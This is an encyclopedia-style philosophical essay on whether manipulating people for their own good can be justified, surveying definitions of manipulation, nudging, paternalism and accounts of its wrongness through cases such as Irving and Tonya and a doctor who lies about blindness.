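# Manipulating people for their own good: whether it can be justified, and the paternalism objection

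## What manipulation for someone's own good is

Manipulation for someone's own good, or benevolent manipulation, is the use of trickery, pressure or slanted presentation to steer people towards choices that will benefit them. Parents do it to children, doctors to patients and friends to one another. Governments and employers became interested after the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein began arguing, in 2003, that small changes in how options are presented could lead people to save more and eat better. Critics object to the means, because the influencer steers the target (the person whose choice is at stake) instead of reasoning with them. They also object that the influencer has made a judgement that was the target's to make, which is the charge of paternalism. The practice is hard to judge because the target may well end up better off.

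The word "manipulation" has been used in English for the psychological control of other people since at least 1828, but philosophers only began publishing papers on its meaning in the 1970s, according to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025). Much of their early interest came from medical ethics, where a patient's consent to treatment seems to lose its force if somebody manipulated the patient into giving it.

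### Three cases

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle imagines a woman, Tonya, who has decided by her own judgement to leave an abusive partner. She later feels drawn to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to hold her to her decision. Noggle doesn't specify the tactic, but suppose Irving plays on her emotions. He finds out what frightens her most about returning, keeps bringing it up, and heightens her fear until going back feels impossible.

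In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, George Tsai describes two roommates. One roommate's abusive ex-boyfriend drops by to see her. The other worries that she will get back together with him and so decides not to tell her that he came.

In the remaining case, from Andreas Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, a doctor wants a patient to exercise and sleep more for the sake of general health. So she tells the patient that blindness is almost certain without these changes, although she knows the risk is minuscule.

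The cases differ in ways that matter later. Irving supports a decision that Tonya has already made. The roommate in Tsai's story says nothing false, but as far as we're told, her friend hasn't made a decision for her to support. The doctor lies outright for a fairly modest gain.

### What counts as manipulation

Noggle separates two questions about manipulation: identification (which influences are manipulative?) and evaluation (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). To help answer the first, he lists ten things Irving might do if honest argument had failed to move Tonya. For example, Irving could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her see that he will sulk if she refuses. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to identify what they have in common.

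According to Cohen, the most popular answer is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would bypass it, if it worked as people imagine. Noggle points out that if bypassing reasoning means shutting down the capacity to deliberate, the definition misses all of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can still deliberate. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, the definition covers far too much. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview hopes to create an impression for which one day's clothes provide little evidence, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Defining manipulation as subverting reasoning misses some manipulation, as in a case Cohen borrows from Moti Gorin. Jacques is convinced that life without God would give him no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the best arguments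 for atheism, and Jacques ends his life. James has manipulated Jacques, even though Jacques made no error in reasoning.

On a rival view, manipulation is a kind of trickery. A lie plants a false belief, while manipulation plants any faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, guilt out of proportion to the offence, or attention fixed on something irrelevant to the choice. This view fits the doctor's case well, but it fits a case in Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* less well. Mark, a horrible cook who takes rejection badly, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he has made. Most people would count this emotional blackmail as a textbook case of manipulation. Yet Mark need not be trying to give Carola a false belief or a misplaced feeling, and she may understand her situation perfectly.

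Some manipulation, like Mark's threat, works by pressure, but not all of it does. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 history of informed consent, described a physician who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a medically necessary drug. The patient, intimidated and anxious to stay on good terms, takes it. This too is manipulation for the target's good. Such cases suggest that manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. But in Cohen's example, someone who wants a friend to pick a certain option mentions it first, knowing that the order of the options affects the choice. That person exerts no pressure, and neither does the silent roommate.

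One solution is to combine the accounts, so that influence counts as manipulation if it fits any of them. Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. His definition covers most cases, but it doesn't explain why people use a single word for such different things.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle proposes that every form of ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty state of mind. In pressure it is akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement, as when someone gives in to nagging just to make it stop. In earlier work, which Cohen quotes, Noggle suggested asking whether the influencer is trying to improve or to degrade the target's "decision-making situation". If Irving reminds Tonya how bad life with her partner was, so that her fear matches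 the danger, he improves her situation and on this view is not manipulating her, however emotional the conversation becomes. He would be manipulating her if he inflated her fear beyond what the facts support. When a partner is violent, it will often be hard to say how much fear is too much.

Cohen doubts that manipulation requires a mistake, and two of his counterexamples are benevolent. In one, a man dithers between two options although one is plainly better by his own standards and he may soon lose the chance to take it. A friend who cares about him hustles and irritates him until he shouts that he will take it, and he does, rightly. In the other, Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and means to follow it himself, but Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does. He therefore gives the advice unenthusiastically, so that she will not guess his plans and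 reject it. Some readers will hesitate to call Michael a manipulator. If Cohen is right that he is one, benevolent manipulation can lead people to choose more sensibly than they otherwise would, and whatever is wrong with it cannot always be that it makes people reason badly.

Cohen himself thinks no definition will work. *Manipulation* (Cohen 2025), a later chapter of the same book, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which people apply on the basis of overlapping features, none of them essential. It gives ten criteria, including getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, a lack of transparency, and making the target a pawn in the influencer's plan. The more of these an act meets, the closer it is to the prototype, and there is no sharp border where manipulation stops. Two of the criteria, the effect on the target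 and whether the influencer acts for his or her own sake, bear directly on benevolent cases, and a kindly manipulator will usually meet neither. The doctor's act still meets several of the others, since she hides what she is doing and exploits a fear. The roommate's meets fewer, so it is further from the prototype.

For Klenk, manipulators are people who choose a method of influence without caring whether it will reveal reasons to the target. This doesn't require ill will, so manipulating someone for their own good is an ordinary case of manipulation. A school cafeteria manager who wants the children to eat more salad, and rearranges the food without caring whether they see why they should, is manipulating them.

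None of these accounts is generally accepted. For moral purposes, a rough definition close to Rudinow's is enough: manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that works by trickery, pressure or exploiting a weakness. This covers the cases of Irving and the doctor, and the roommate's too if silence can be a trick. Stokke gives some support for thinking it can. A husband who hides the sleeping pills from his wife without saying anything keeps her from having a true belief about what is in the house, and on many views of deception that is enough to deceive her.

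### Lying, coercion, persuasion and nudging

Lying and manipulation overlap, but either can occur without the other. The doctor does both. But Stokke also describes police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly, when he died in pain. They lie for her sake, but they are not steering her towards any particular choice, and it sounds odd to say that they manipulate her. Cohen adds the example of a man in a foul mood who lies to a stranger asking for directions, answering "No clue!" just to get rid of him. People can also manipulate others without saying anything false. Cohen cites research on people who asked to jump a queue for a photocopier. Those who added "because I have to make some copies" did about as well as those who said they were in a rush, even though everyone in the queue had copies to make, so this was no reason to let them go first.

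Coercion changes people's options, typically by threatening to make one of them much worse. Manipulation, according to Joseph Raz, doesn't change the options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The amount of pressure doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a bored millionaire who offers you a million dollars for them just to see what you will do. The offer may be much harder to resist, but people still call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

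Rational persuasion is influencing someone with reasons and evidence that the influencer considers good. Tsai, quoted by Duncan, describes it as "the activity of offering reasons, evidence, or arguments to another person". In practice it is seldom the only influence involved, because anyone who gives good reasons also gives them in some tone of voice and in some order. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, holds that argument and other kinds of influence are too intertwined for definitions to rely on the contrast as heavily as they do.

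Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts what people choose without removing any option or greatly changing what it costs. Gerald Dworkin collects the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*: putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, and painting lane lines closer together before a sharp bend so that drivers think they are going faster than they are. Framing, or describing the same facts in different words, can also be a nudge. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of people survive it than when told that 10% die.

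Some nudges, such as warning labels and calorie figures, merely inform, and Dworkin remarks that counting them as manipulation makes the word too broad to be useful. The dispute is about nudges that exploit a quirk of the mind. Noggle holds that placing salad at eye level can be manipulative, because it gets customers to respond to something that has no bearing on which food is better. Cohen answers that taking what is in front of you is sensible on a short lunch break, so the customer has made no error.

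Intuitions about such cases may also be politically biased. Dworkin reports experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which people on the political left supported nudges when the example was a liberal policy and opposed them when it was a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse. So people may, at least sometimes, call a nudge "manipulative" because they already dislike its goal.

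### Definitions that decide the moral question

The definition of manipulation can settle in advance whether benevolent manipulation is ever acceptable, or even whether it exists. Anne Barnhill (2014) defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways "typically not in her ..." or likely not in her self-interest in the present context. Klenk takes this to require that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest. On that reading, the doctor whose patient becomes fitter has not manipulated anyone, which is hard to believe. The word "typically" also allows a weaker reading, on which the doctor still manipulates because false beliefs about one's own health usually do harm, even if this one happens to do good. Benevolent manipulation then exists but is atypical, so an objection based on typical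 cases, such as swindles and abusive relationships, may not apply to it.

Defining manipulation as wrongful influence is a more direct way to prejudge whether it can be justified. The doctor's conduct would then count as manipulation only once somebody had shown it to be wrong, and manipulation for someone's own good could never be justified, just as murder can't be if it means wrongful homicide. This would be true by definition, so we would learn nothing about the doctor from it. Allen Wood argues for using the word to pick out facts about a situation, and then asking what those facts justify. Noggle reports that most philosophers agree with him, though many of them want a definition that at least helps to explain why the word sounds like an accusation.

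Very broad definitions bias the answer the other way. Cohen counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as quietly soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. That is plausible enough for tact, but it does little to justify what the doctor does, which is much less common and much less gentle.

### Paternalism

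On Dworkin's account, paternalism is interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, by act or omission, without their consent and only because one believes it will promote their welfare, interests or values. Autonomy here means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values.

The doctor meets all three conditions, since Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases of interference. The roommate's case is less certain. Dworkin also lists withholding information "that the person has a right to have", and most people would say a woman has a right to know who came to her door asking for her. But that is a moral judgement, so the definition is less neutral than it looked. Dworkin notices this problem and accepts that the concept may not be purely descriptive. Irving's case is also uncertain, because he interferes with how Tonya deliberates today to protect what she decided earlier.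 It is debatable whether this reduces or increases her autonomy.

Other definitions don't require interference. Danny Scoccia, whom Stokke quotes, counts as paternalistic any use of means other than rational persuasion to hinder, pre-empt or influence people's choices for their own prudential good. His example is a father who pays his teenage son $50 for every random drug test the boy passes. The son accepts gladly and loses no option, but the father is acting because he doubts his son's strength of will. Manipulating adults for their own good is always paternalistic by Scoccia's definition, but by Dworkin's only if it interferes with liberty or autonomy, which it normally will.

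Manipulation and paternalism can each occur without the other. A swindler manipulates without any thought for the victim's good, and a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic without manipulating anybody. Benevolent manipulation is also paternalistic, so anyone defending it has to answer the objections to both.

Paternalists can be divided in two ways. Soft paternalists would intervene only where a choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge who cannot understand a shouted warning. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him go on if he does. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes permissible to stop him even if he knows. Weak and strong paternalists differ over what an intervention may correct. Weak paternalists correct people's means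 to their own ends, for example by making drivers who prefer safety to convenience wear seatbelts. Strong paternalists will overrule the ends themselves. If a motorcyclist truly prefers the wind in her hair to greater safety, a strong paternalist may decide that her preference is wrong and make her wear a helmet.

Nudgers say they help people get what they already want, which would make them weak paternalists at most. The doctor can say the same if her patient wants to be healthy and only lacks discipline. But she can't justify her action as soft paternalism, which permits stepping in to inform an uninformed choice, because she made her patient's choice less informed. Irving has a better claim than the doctor to be both a weak and a soft paternalist if Tonya's temptation is temporary and clouds her judgement. If she has reconsidered, understands what she is choosing, and now wants to go back,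 he is a hard paternalist and perhaps a strong one.

### Measuring long-term interests

Anyone who manipulates people for their own good needs some idea of what that good is. A person's long-term interests are what is good for them over their whole life. The influencer can judge these interests by the target's present goals, by what the target will think on looking back, or by an objective standard, such as health and safety, that applies whatever the target thinks. The patient who ought to exercise benefits by nearly any of these measures, leaving aside the harm of a needless fear of going blind. So does Tonya, if her settled decision counts for more than her passing wish.

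The roommate's case is harder. Suppose that her friend still loves the ex-boyfriend and hopes for a reconciliation. The roommate's silence about his visit then works against the friend's present goals. The friend also wants not to be hurt, and a weak paternalist will say that going back to him defeats that end, but the roommate has set aside the friend's own ranking of the two goals. If the friend learns of the visit five years later, when she is safe and living with someone else, she might be grateful, or she might resent her roommate more than she ever resented him. The silence also influences her reaction, because it shapes the life from which she will look back. If she never learns of the visit, she will never judge the silence.

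An objective standard of physical safety clearly favors keeping quiet, but even that answer depends on what the standard includes. Dworkin observes that if a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent and making their own decisions, facts about health and income can't settle whether paternalistic treatment leaves them better off. So the roommate may sincerely believe that she is serving her friend's long-term interests and be right by one measure and wrong by another, even if she has made no mistake about the ex-boyfriend.

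### Absolute, pro tanto and presumptive wrongness

Whether benevolent manipulation can be justified also depends on whether manipulation is absolutely wrong, meaning that no consequence can justify it. Noggle tests this with a different Tonya, a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. An interrogator could manipulate her into revealing where it is, and few philosophers are prepared to say that he must not do so. There is a separate dispute about why manipulation is wrong, whether because it harms people, reduces their autonomy or treats them as things.

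Calling manipulation pro tanto wrong means that it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. It still counts even when outweighed. For example, an interrogator may be justified in manipulating a terrorist, but he should use an honest method instead if one would work equally well.

Calling manipulation presumptively wrong means that it is wrong unless special circumstances outweigh the objection to it or cancel that objection altogether. If the objection is cancelled, there is nothing left to regret, as when a footballer misleads an opponent by feinting to the left. Nobody thinks a more candid way past the opponent would have been morally better. Marcia Baron defends a view of this kind, and Noggle finds it more plausible than its simpler rivals. The view also provides a practical test for benevolent cases, which is whether the influencer should have preferred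 an honest method if one had been available and would have worked.

Noggle applies something like this test to the case of Tonya and her abusive partner. It seems to him that Irving's tactic is not wrong on balance, but is still pro tanto wrong because it would have been better to find another way to help her keep to her decision. Dworkin similarly thinks there is always a reason against lies such as the doctor's, because they abuse the trust people place in assertions, and that their justification depends on whether the benefit is large enough. Getting someone to sleep and exercise a little more seems a weak justification for making them dread blindness.

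Tsai goes further about the roommate, arguing that a close relationship can cancel the paternalism objection, so that an act that would be pro tanto wrong from a near-stranger may not be objectionable at all from a friend. But he leaves open that his cases may be objectionable on other grounds, and deception is an obvious candidate. The roommate could be entitled to look after her friend in ways a stranger is not, and still have wronged her by hiding the visit.

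## Why manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person

Noggle concluded that Irving's frightening Tonya into keeping to her decision was pro tanto wrong, though justified on balance. It is hard to say what makes it wrong, since Tonya wanted to leave and is safer staying away from a man who abused her. Deception can't be the whole answer, because people can manipulate without deceiving anyone. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle retells a story in which B. F. Skinner's students, without telling him anything false, soon had him lecturing from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Philosophers have offered at least half a dozen explanations of what is wrong with manipulation, and these lead to different verdicts on Irving.

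### Harm

The simplest explanation is that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it leaves the target worse off. This fits swindlers and abusive partners well. But it implies that if Irving's manipulation leaves Tonya better off, he did nothing wrong, not even pro tanto. The same would hold for all well-meant manipulation that benefits its target.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle reports that this conclusion strikes most people as implausible and that few philosophers, if any, defend it. He points out that critics who call a paternalistic nudge manipulative don't withdraw the charge when they learn that it benefits people, so they can't have meant only that it does harm. This shows only what the critics believe, and they could be mistaken. A better argument compares two ways of producing the same benefit. Suppose an honest conversation would have kept Tonya away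 from her ex-partner just as surely as a frightening one. If only harm mattered, Irving would have had no reason to prefer either, yet most people think he should have chosen the honest conversation.

Defenders of the harm account can reply that manipulation usually does some harm. Tonya has to live with the terror. She may find out what Irving did and stop trusting him when she most needs a friend. Some tactics would harm her more than others. If Irving had made her doubt her own judgement, he would have weakened what she needs to stay away, and Noggle suggests that such tactics may leave people more vulnerable to further manipulation. So perhaps people prefer the honest conversation only because it is likely to do less harm.

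To rule this out, we have to imagine that the fear fades within a week, Tonya never learns what Irving did, and nothing else goes wrong. The honest conversation still seems better, though by a smaller margin. Intuitions about such a simplified case deserve only moderate trust, since people may keep imagining the usual harms after being told to leave them out. Someone could also count the manipulation itself as a harm to Tonya, however well things turn out. But then they need to say what she has lost, and the usual answer is autonomy.

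### Autonomy

According to the argument from autonomy, it is pro tanto wrong to interfere with people's governing of their own lives. Manipulators do this by getting a decision out of someone by means other than that person's own judgement, so manipulation is pro tanto wrong whether or not the target benefits. The argument applies easily to the doctor who threatens her patient with blindness, since the patient decides how to live based on a danger that hardly exists. Irving's case is harder, because the decision he protects was Tonya's own. Noggle adds the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own choices. Tonya and the student arguably end up with more autonomy than they would otherwise have had.

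Someone who holds the autonomy account could conclude that neither Irving nor the teacher did anything wrong. Noggle finds it more plausible that Irving lowers Tonya's autonomy for a while but raises it overall. The temporary loss explains why an honest method would have been better, and the overall gain explains why the act is still justified. But this treats autonomy as a quantity that people may reduce now to increase it later. Many who value autonomy think of it as a limit on what we may do to each other, just as most people think it wrong to break a promise even if breaking it would lead to more promise-keeping. They will say that Irving acted wrongly however much autonomy Tonya gains.

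Irving also seems to have a better excuse than the teacher, because he is protecting a decision Tonya had already made, while the student had decided nothing. Adding up the autonomy each produces could favor the teacher instead, since the student might gain far more autonomy from her class than Tonya does from staying away. This casts doubt on the adding up. Irving's excuse may depend on whose decision he serves rather than on how much autonomy he produces.

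People can also lose something when a well-meant intervention changes why they act. Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026), in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy*, hold that many actions express something because of the reasons behind them, and that people shape a meaningful life partly by controlling what their actions express. They argue that well-meaning interventions can undermine people's opportunities to do this. They don't focus on manipulation, but the idea applies to Tonya. Her staying away expresses self-respect if she does it because she thinks she deserves better, but much less if she does it because Irving has terrified her, even though she spends the night in the same safe place.

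In a 2005 article that Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that when people have a duty not to manipulate each other, the duty has little to do with the value of autonomy. She says that manipulators don't take away their targets' power to choose but usually rely on it, and that somebody who makes her own choice has not lost her autonomy. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would refuse all manipulation, because much of it is "quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which often grows with the help of behavior that we could fairly call manipulative. She doesn't conclude that people may manipulate each other as they please.

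Irving needs Tonya to choose, because he won't confine her, but Noggle suggests answering Buss that autonomy involves more than making a choice. False beliefs can leave people's values and reasoning intact and still make them less able to achieve their chosen ends, and Noggle finds it plausible to call this a loss of autonomy. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that false beliefs or ignorance compromise a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. They may disagree partly about whether autonomy is control over one's decisions or over their results.

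Even if Taylor is wrong, Noggle's answer does little to show what is wrong with benevolent manipulation. Irving's exaggerations make Tonya more able to achieve the end she chose, which was to stay away. If false beliefs reduce autonomy by frustrating people's ends, then false beliefs that serve those ends should increase it. Anyone who objects to Irving on grounds of autonomy has to hold that self-government includes deciding with an accurate understanding of one's situation, whatever the outcome. Many people do value that, but it is a further claim that needs its own defence.

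Buss's other point, that people welcome some manipulation, depends on her example. Noggle replies that the kinds an autonomous person would accept may not be the wrongful kinds. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, are more critical of manipulation in romance. They think the most successful seductions may combine deception with exploiting a weakness, and that both attack a person's autonomy. Patrick Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, discusses a milder case, in which a man wears cologne on a date, hoping his companion will be attracted to him without thinking about why. Todd suggests that she can't complain of manipulation, because anyone who agrees to a date knows that such tactics are likely. If he is right, people may welcome manipulation in courtship partly because they know the rules. Tonya has no such warning, because she is talking to a friend about whether she is safe and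 expects him to tell her what he really thinks.

### Treating people as things

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...". She suggests that respecting people as rational agents means trying to move them by reasons one believes to be good, whereas manipulators use whatever works and so treat the target as a device to operate. This is true even when the manipulation is skilful and benefits the target, so the objection applies to Irving. When he chooses which fear to dwell on, he considers whether it will keep Tonya away, not whether it gives her a good reason to stay away.

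In Irving's defence, he first tries honest reasons in Noggle's original example, without success. Unlike a swindler, he cares whether Tonya has good reason to stay away. But Mills's complaint is about how Irving treats her when he inflates her fear, and his earlier efforts don't change that.

This line of thought owes a good deal to Kant, but Noggle warns against following Kant too closely. If respect allowed only unemotional argument, Irving could not remind Tonya with any feeling of what her life used to be like. Few people think such a reminder would be wrong, so the objection has to be to emotions that don't fit the facts. Kant's followers might also condemn manipulation too broadly. As Todd points out, anyone who believes that treating people merely as means is always wrong, and that manipulators always do so, will conclude that nothing can excuse or justify manipulation. Irving's act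 would then be wrong on balance, and so would tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

The idea that manipulators use people is hard to apply to benevolent cases such as Irving's, because he isn't using Tonya to get anything for himself. Massimo Renzo tried to resolve this difficulty in 2025. He argues that manipulators use their targets' ability to act on reasons, rather than bypassing it, by arranging things so that the target's own deliberation serves the manipulator's end. Renzo says that a manipulator who wants the target to achieve her own goals treats her happiness as his end, but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing, "I am still imposing my end on you".

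Taken alone, that remark would condemn much innocent help. A friend who fixes Tonya's car as a surprise, so that she can drive to her sister's, has also made her success his goal without consulting her, yet nobody thinks he has wronged her. Renzo defines manipulation as interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. He can answer that fixing the car has neither effect, because it leaves Tonya's deliberation alone.

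In a harder case, a friend calls Tonya every evening at the hour when she is most tempted to go back, and makes small talk until the urge passes. He influences what she does without giving her any reasons. But he doesn't make her respond worse to the reasons she has, so Renzo can excuse him too. Irving, by contrast, gets her to do the right thing for the wrong reason, a fear that exceeds the danger.

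Renzo's argument therefore doesn't condemn innocent help, but only because he requires interference with someone's response to reasons. The idea of imposing an end contributes little to this result, since it would apply equally to a father who secretly pays off debts his daughter was determined to clear by herself. He may have wronged her, but he hasn't manipulated her, and the complaint against him sounds like one about paternalism.

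Noggle objects that theories relying on interference with reasons are hard to assess until we know which sort of reason matters, because philosophers recognise many sorts. The relevant reasons might be objective facts about Tonya's safety or considerations as they look to her. Irving could improve her response to one sort while damaging her response to the other.

### Mistakes that cancel mistakes

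Noggle's own explanation follows from his definition. If manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and mistakes are bad, then manipulation is bad because it induces them. Tonya ends up more frightened than the facts warrant, and this counts against what Irving did even though she is safer.

But Tonya may have been making a mistake already. Suppose loneliness has dulled her memory of how bad things were, so she is much less afraid of her ex-partner than she should be. Irving falsely tells her that the man has bought a gun, which raises her fear to roughly the level that his real record of violence justifies. She now has one more false belief, but her sense of the danger is more accurate.

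Whether Irving has done something bad depends on why mistakes are bad. If they are bad because they lead people away from what they have reason to do, then a mistake that cancels another isn't bad, and he has done nothing bad. If every mistake is bad in itself, the false belief about the gun is a small evil that a larger good outweighs, which is close to Noggle's verdict.

A woman whose watch runs five minutes slow will still catch her train if a friend tells her it leaves five minutes earlier than it does, because the two errors cancel out. But she will be wrong again once she corrects the watch, or if she tells someone else the departure time, and she would surely rather have been told that her watch was slow. Tonya's false belief about the gun similarly keeps her away this week, but she may repeat it to the police, and if she finds out there is no gun, she may start to doubt the true things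 Irving told her.

Mistakes can cancel each other out, but only for a particular choice, so the correction is fragile. That is a good reason to prefer the truth. But it mostly concerns what might go wrong for Tonya later, so anyone who uses it to condemn benevolent manipulation is relying on harm more than they may have intended.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle also mentions the worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and that the badness of a mistake may not explain why. If Tonya had come to believe there was a gun by misreading a receipt, she would have made the same mistake, but nobody would have wronged her.

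An older version of Noggle's theory does better on this point. As Werner (2024) summarises it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, manipulators intentionally make people's attitudes conform less closely than they otherwise would to norms that the manipulators themselves endorse. This makes manipulation resemble lying, which could explain why it is pro tanto wrong. A liar presents as true what he thinks is false, and Irving induces a fear that he thinks is excessive. His insincerity would then be what makes the act wrong, and a receipt can't be insincere. But the false story about the gun is a problem for this theory too, because it makes Tonya's belief conform less closely to Irving's standards and her fear conform more closely. It isn't obvious which of the two should determine whether he manipulates her.

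### Infringing other rights

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that philosophers are mistaken to explain the wrong of manipulation by its effect on people's reasoning. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, sets out Gibert's argument to answer it. The argument starts with manipulation that seems to wrong nobody. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, so that after seeing the high prices he will pay more for the rest. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts making risky, bad plays. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity, and nobody owes him an apology. All three make someone's reasoning worse. If that were what makes manipulation wrong, all three would be at least pro tanto wrong, and Gibert thinks none is.

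She concludes that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the target has against interference. For example, she thinks it is permissible to play to a man's ego in a business negotiation, but wrong to bring up sensitive information about him so that he is too ashamed to bargain well.

Parmer doubts that Gibert's cases show so much. Nobody owes a hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, because he has forfeited his right to object, yet locking people up is still presumptively wrong. Boxers may knock each other out, but no one infers that knocking people out is generally unobjectionable. Parmer also thinks the cases are more controversial than she allows. Referees can penalise rugby players for faking an injury, and American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead a jury. When manipulation is permissible in games or negotiations,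 he suggests, it is because conventions suspend the usual objection for the sake of some shared good, such as the pleasure of the game.

Gibert's examples are a poor guide to benevolent manipulation, because the targets in most of them are opponents or customers, who know that the other side is trying to win or sell. No such convention applies when a friend talks to Tonya about her safety.

On Gibert's theory, Irving does wrong only if he infringes a right. She recognises a right not to be misled, which she uses to explain a case in which two friends, Molly and Sue, are both romantically interested in Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Irving infringes the same right if he exaggerates the danger. If he says only true things but repeats the worst of them until Tonya is terrified,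 it is much less clear that he infringes any right, and so much less clear that he does anything wrong.

The theory's verdict is firmer in the doctor's case, since the patient surely has a right not to be misled about the risk of going blind. In the silent roommate's case, the verdict depends on whether her friend had a right to know who came to the door, which does seem to be the central question.

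Gibert explains in her introduction that the rights she describes may or may not be grounded in the capacity for autonomous action, but are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously (Soziopolis, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023). So if Irving has infringed one of Tonya's rights, he can't excuse himself by showing that she has more autonomy as a result, just as someone who takes your savings without asking can't excuse the theft by investing them well.

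The list of rights is the weak point because Gibert offers no general theory of them. Parmer finds it ad hoc to accept a right not to be misled while rejecting a right not to be manipulated. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein accepts a moral right not to be manipulated, and thinks that both Kantians and those who care only about welfare have grounds to endorse it. If this right exists, Irving infringes it even when everything he says is true.

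Parmer also points out that people constantly complain about manipulation itself. If Gibert is right, those complaints are always really about something else, and she has to explain why so many people get this wrong. This seems a smaller problem for her view than he suggests. People who complain that a colleague went behind their back usually object to what the colleague did, and they aren't badly confused just because they mention how the colleague did it.

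### Character and relationships

Marcia Baron, writing in 2003, treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a tendency to go too far in influencing other people. People can go wrong in how much they try to influence others, how and when they do it, whom they try to influence, and for what ends. Someone who manipulates a person for a good end can therefore still go wrong in the other ways.

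Baron also describes the opposite vice of holding back when one ought to step in, such as letting a drunk person drive home. Leaving Tonya alone is therefore not automatically the respectful option for Irving. If he states his view once and then helps her pack, he may be failing her too. Whether he goes too far in frightening her depends on how hard he tried to reason with her, how serious the danger is, and perhaps whether he makes a habit of managing his friends' lives.

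Irving's sincere concern for Tonya doesn't settle the question in his favor. Baron argued in a later paper that manipulators can be merely reckless about how they get others to do what they want, and needn't be aware that they are. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts are a way of making them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Irving might likewise believe he is only worried about Tonya when he also wants her to need him.

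In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle objects that excess is too broad a category. A person who keeps pressing unwelcome but rational arguments on someone who has the right to decide for herself also goes too far, but he isn't manipulating her. Another difficulty is that vices are lasting traits. If Irving is normally restrained but frightens Tonya once, in desperation, he may show no vice, but she could still have a complaint. Baron's idea is better at explaining why people are wary of friends who habitually manipulate others for their own good than at explaining what is wrong with a single act.

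The philosopher Patricia Greenspan holds that manipulation involves "setting up unfair terms of social exchange", which places the fault in the relationship. Irving can frighten Tonya so effectively because she confided her fears to him as a friend. Using them to manipulate her seems unfair even though he does it for her sake, and it would be worse if she had confided in him only because he promised to let her make up her own mind. On this view, whether benevolent manipulation is wrong depends on what the two people can fairly expect of each other.

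### Whether manipulation is bad at all

Most of these accounts try to explain a presumption against manipulation, but Gibert denies that there is one. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, also argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no relevant wrong-making feature is present in every case. Some manipulators don't deceive, some don't exploit anyone, and some show no disrespect for autonomy. He argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto bad either. It is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire, and he thinks something so indispensable to a good human life can't be bad at its core.

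The second argument is weaker than the first. Surgery is also indispensable, but cutting people open is still bad in one respect, which is why surgeons look for less invasive methods. To show that manipulation isn't like surgery, Cohen needs cases in which an honest alternative would have been no better at all. Everyday tact may provide such cases. For example, it's hard to believe that a host should reason with a nervous guest about his insecurities instead of flattering him a little.

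The argument about wrong-making features is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that Irving did nothing wrong. Even if manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong, because no single fault is common to all of it, a particular manipulator may still commit a fault that is common to some of it. Irving exploits Tonya's fear, and if he exaggerates he also deceives her. If Cohen is right, we can't condemn Irving simply by calling what he did manipulation. We have to say which of these things he did and why it was wrong to do it to her.

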